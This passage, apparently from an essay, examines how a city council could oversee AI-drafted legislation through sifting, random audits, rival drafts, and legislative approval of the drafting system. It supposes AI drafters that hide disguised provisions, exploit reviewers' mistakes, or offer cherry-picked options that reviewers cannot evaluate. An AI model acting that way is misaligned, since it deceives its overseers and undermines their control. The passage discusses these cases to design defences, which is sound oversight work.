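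The UK Parliament has tried independent sorting. Under a 2018 Act on leaving the European Union, ministers propose which statutory instruments should have the lighter procedure, and a committee in either House can recommend the stricter one. Ministers may refuse but must give reasons, according to UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process*. UK Parliament's *SLSC Sifting of proposed negatives* reports that the committees have ten sitting days to act and that no minister had refused a recommendation by March 2025. This suggests that a sorting body can have influence without binding power, although ministers give up little by accepting the stricter procedure, since they almost always win the vote it requires.

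In the city, the AI system could suggest a class for each provision, but the review office should decide. A single councillor should be able to move a provision to a stricter class, but moving it to a looser class should require a majority.

Random audits would test whether the office sorts provisions correctly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that people at AI companies explain selected pieces of their work to independent auditors, without AI help. If they can't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that work. A city auditor could similarly ask the official who classed a provision as minor to explain what it changes. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 5 percent of items would fail, 45 random audits have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 audits have a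 99 percent chance.

After a failure, the office should re-sort that official's other provisions. These audits, like random checks of the ledger, have only a 9 percent chance of selecting a single disguised provision, so auditors should also choose some provisions based on risk, such as any that mention personal data or the vendor.

### Amendments and rival drafts

Sorting and auditing help councillors refuse what they don't want, but don't help them get anything the drafter left out. A right to amend would let them add it, but this conflicts with the cooling-off period, because a new text needs a new wait. The council could let members delete a provision without a new wait if the office has confirmed that the rest works without it. An addition should restart the wait only for its own group.

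Councillors could also ask a second drafter for a competing text. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, the ratifier wanted 3, refusal meant 0, and a proposer who wanted 10 could get 6. With two drafts, the ratifier can choose whichever is closer to 3. If the second drafter wants 0, it can beat 6 by offering 0.1. The first drafter can then win with 5.8, the second with 0.3, and so on until both offer 3.

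A second drafter that wants 5 would offer 5 and win. But if the second drafter also wants 10, neither has a reason to offer less than 6, and the ratifier gains nothing from the second draft. The council could pay a fee for the winning draft, so that even drafters with identical goals would compete. However, the fee would reward drafters for winning approval, and so for exploiting reviewers' mistakes.

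Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. Suppose several AI systems advise a doctor, and each favours a different company's drugs but otherwise wants patients to recover. The biases cancel out, so the doctor's goals are close to a weighted mix of the systems' goals. If the doctor tests all the systems and picks the most useful one, competition leads to a result nearly as good as a perfectly aligned system would give. If the result were much worse, at least one provider could do better by its own standards by offering what the perfectly aligned system would.

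The proof requires the doctor to evaluate the systems accurately, which reviewers can't do when the drafter is far more capable than they are. It also fails if all the systems have the same bias, for example towards giving AI more to do. Collina and colleagues show that advisers with opposite biases can leave the user worse off when each is unaware of the other, so a city should tell its drafters that they have rivals.

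### Whether similar models would compete

Today's models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both answered a question wrong in one large set of four-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

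*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones. For three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number is about 2.1.

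Rival drafts protect better against a biased proposer than against an error the drafters share. Two drafters with different goals could compete over who should pay for flood defences and still overlook the same flood risk, so neither would point it out.

Models also seem to write alike, though how much is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models and found that different ones often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier study's measure counted 20 to 32 percent of paired answers with different ideas as near-matches. Much of the similarity may come from answering the same request, though some remained after the later study allowed for this. The original study had no human answers for comparison.

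Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers just by changing the prompts. The city could therefore give its drafters different briefs, such as one written by a tenants' group and another by the union for benefits staff.

It could also choose the people who write the briefs by lot. In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2025) study a procedure in which a randomly chosen member of a group makes a proposal, the group votes on it against the current policy, and another random member then challenges the winner. On a single scale such as spending, the middle voter's favourite wins with a probability above 96.8 percent within six rounds, and often within two. A proposer who asks for too much risks a later proposal from the opposite side, so most propose the middle option straight away. This works only if the proposers come from both sides, so it would fail if they were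 all copies of one model with the same brief.

Asking one drafter for several options is a poor substitute. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a ratifier who can evaluate a proposal only some of the time. In one example, the proposer picks from eight workable policies, and the ratifier has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate the one it picks. The proposer offers a policy that benefits both sides about 84 percent of the time, but the ratifier approves only 34 percent of all proposals, for fear that the one offered benefits only the proposer.

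If the proposer has to offer two options, approval falls to about 25 percent. The proposer can include a good option for a ratifier that can tell the two apart and a bad one for a ratifier that can't. The ratifier still ends up slightly better off, because it can choose the good option whenever it can evaluate both. But when the proposer has very many policies to choose from, a ratifier that can't evaluate them should trust the menu only if it includes at least 37 percent of those policies. For example, an AI system with 1,000 workable drafts would have to show about 370.

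Better-informed ratifiers can benefit both sides in this model, because more of the good proposals pass. A company that sells AI drafting therefore has some reason to welcome audits.

### Consent to the drafting system

Ratifiers could also decide which AI system drafts the policy. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), a proposal from the Institute for Law and AI, applies a similar idea to the US government. Congress would ban the executive branch from using AI in certain "Protected Use Cases" unless Congress had approved the particular system. Possible protected uses include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.

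The president would send Congress a detailed plan covering the system's design and test results, its safeguards, who could use it and what changes they could make. Congress could then amend the plan and approve it as an ordinary law. Congress could also add an expiry date, or make the approval void if the government broke the conditions. Federal employees and vendors who knowingly ignored the ban would face penalties.

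O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. A single AI system might eventually do the work of a whole department, so its design could matter as much as the choice of the person in charge. A government could also build an AI system that always obeys, whereas soldiers and civil servants can refuse unlawful orders. Congress can't foresee every design choice well enough to write rules for it, but it can assess a specific system.

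This would give Congress directive power as well as a veto. Refusing the initial approval would also cause relatively little disruption, because the system would stay off and people would carry on as before. As with other expiry dates, refusing to renew the approval years later could be much more disruptive. O'Keefe would also let agencies develop and test systems without approval, but warns that they could abuse a loose definition of testing. A large trial on real cases could easily become a fait accompli.

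The main objection is that a gridlocked Congress without enough technical expertise would block useful systems or approve bad ones. O'Keefe accepts this concern as reasonable but thinks that transforming government with AI would be disastrous without stronger oversight. The proposal includes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staff and some shared nonpartisan experts. The office would help members judge a system, but it wouldn't make them agree.

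Drafting laws is not on O'Keefe's list of candidates, but the city council could use the same approach. It could approve the AI model, its instructions, the data it can access and the vendor's measure of success. If the vendor rewarded the system for the share of drafts that passed, councillors could reject the system before it wrote anything. A 200-hour review would take a sixth of the office's hours for the year and apply to every later draft.

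Approving the drafting system can't replace reading its drafts, because a well-designed system can still write a bad provision. The vendor may also replace the model within months. O'Keefe suggests that an approval should list permitted changes, such as security fixes, and forbidden ones, such as riskier new uses. A new model or new instructions for the drafting system should require another vote.
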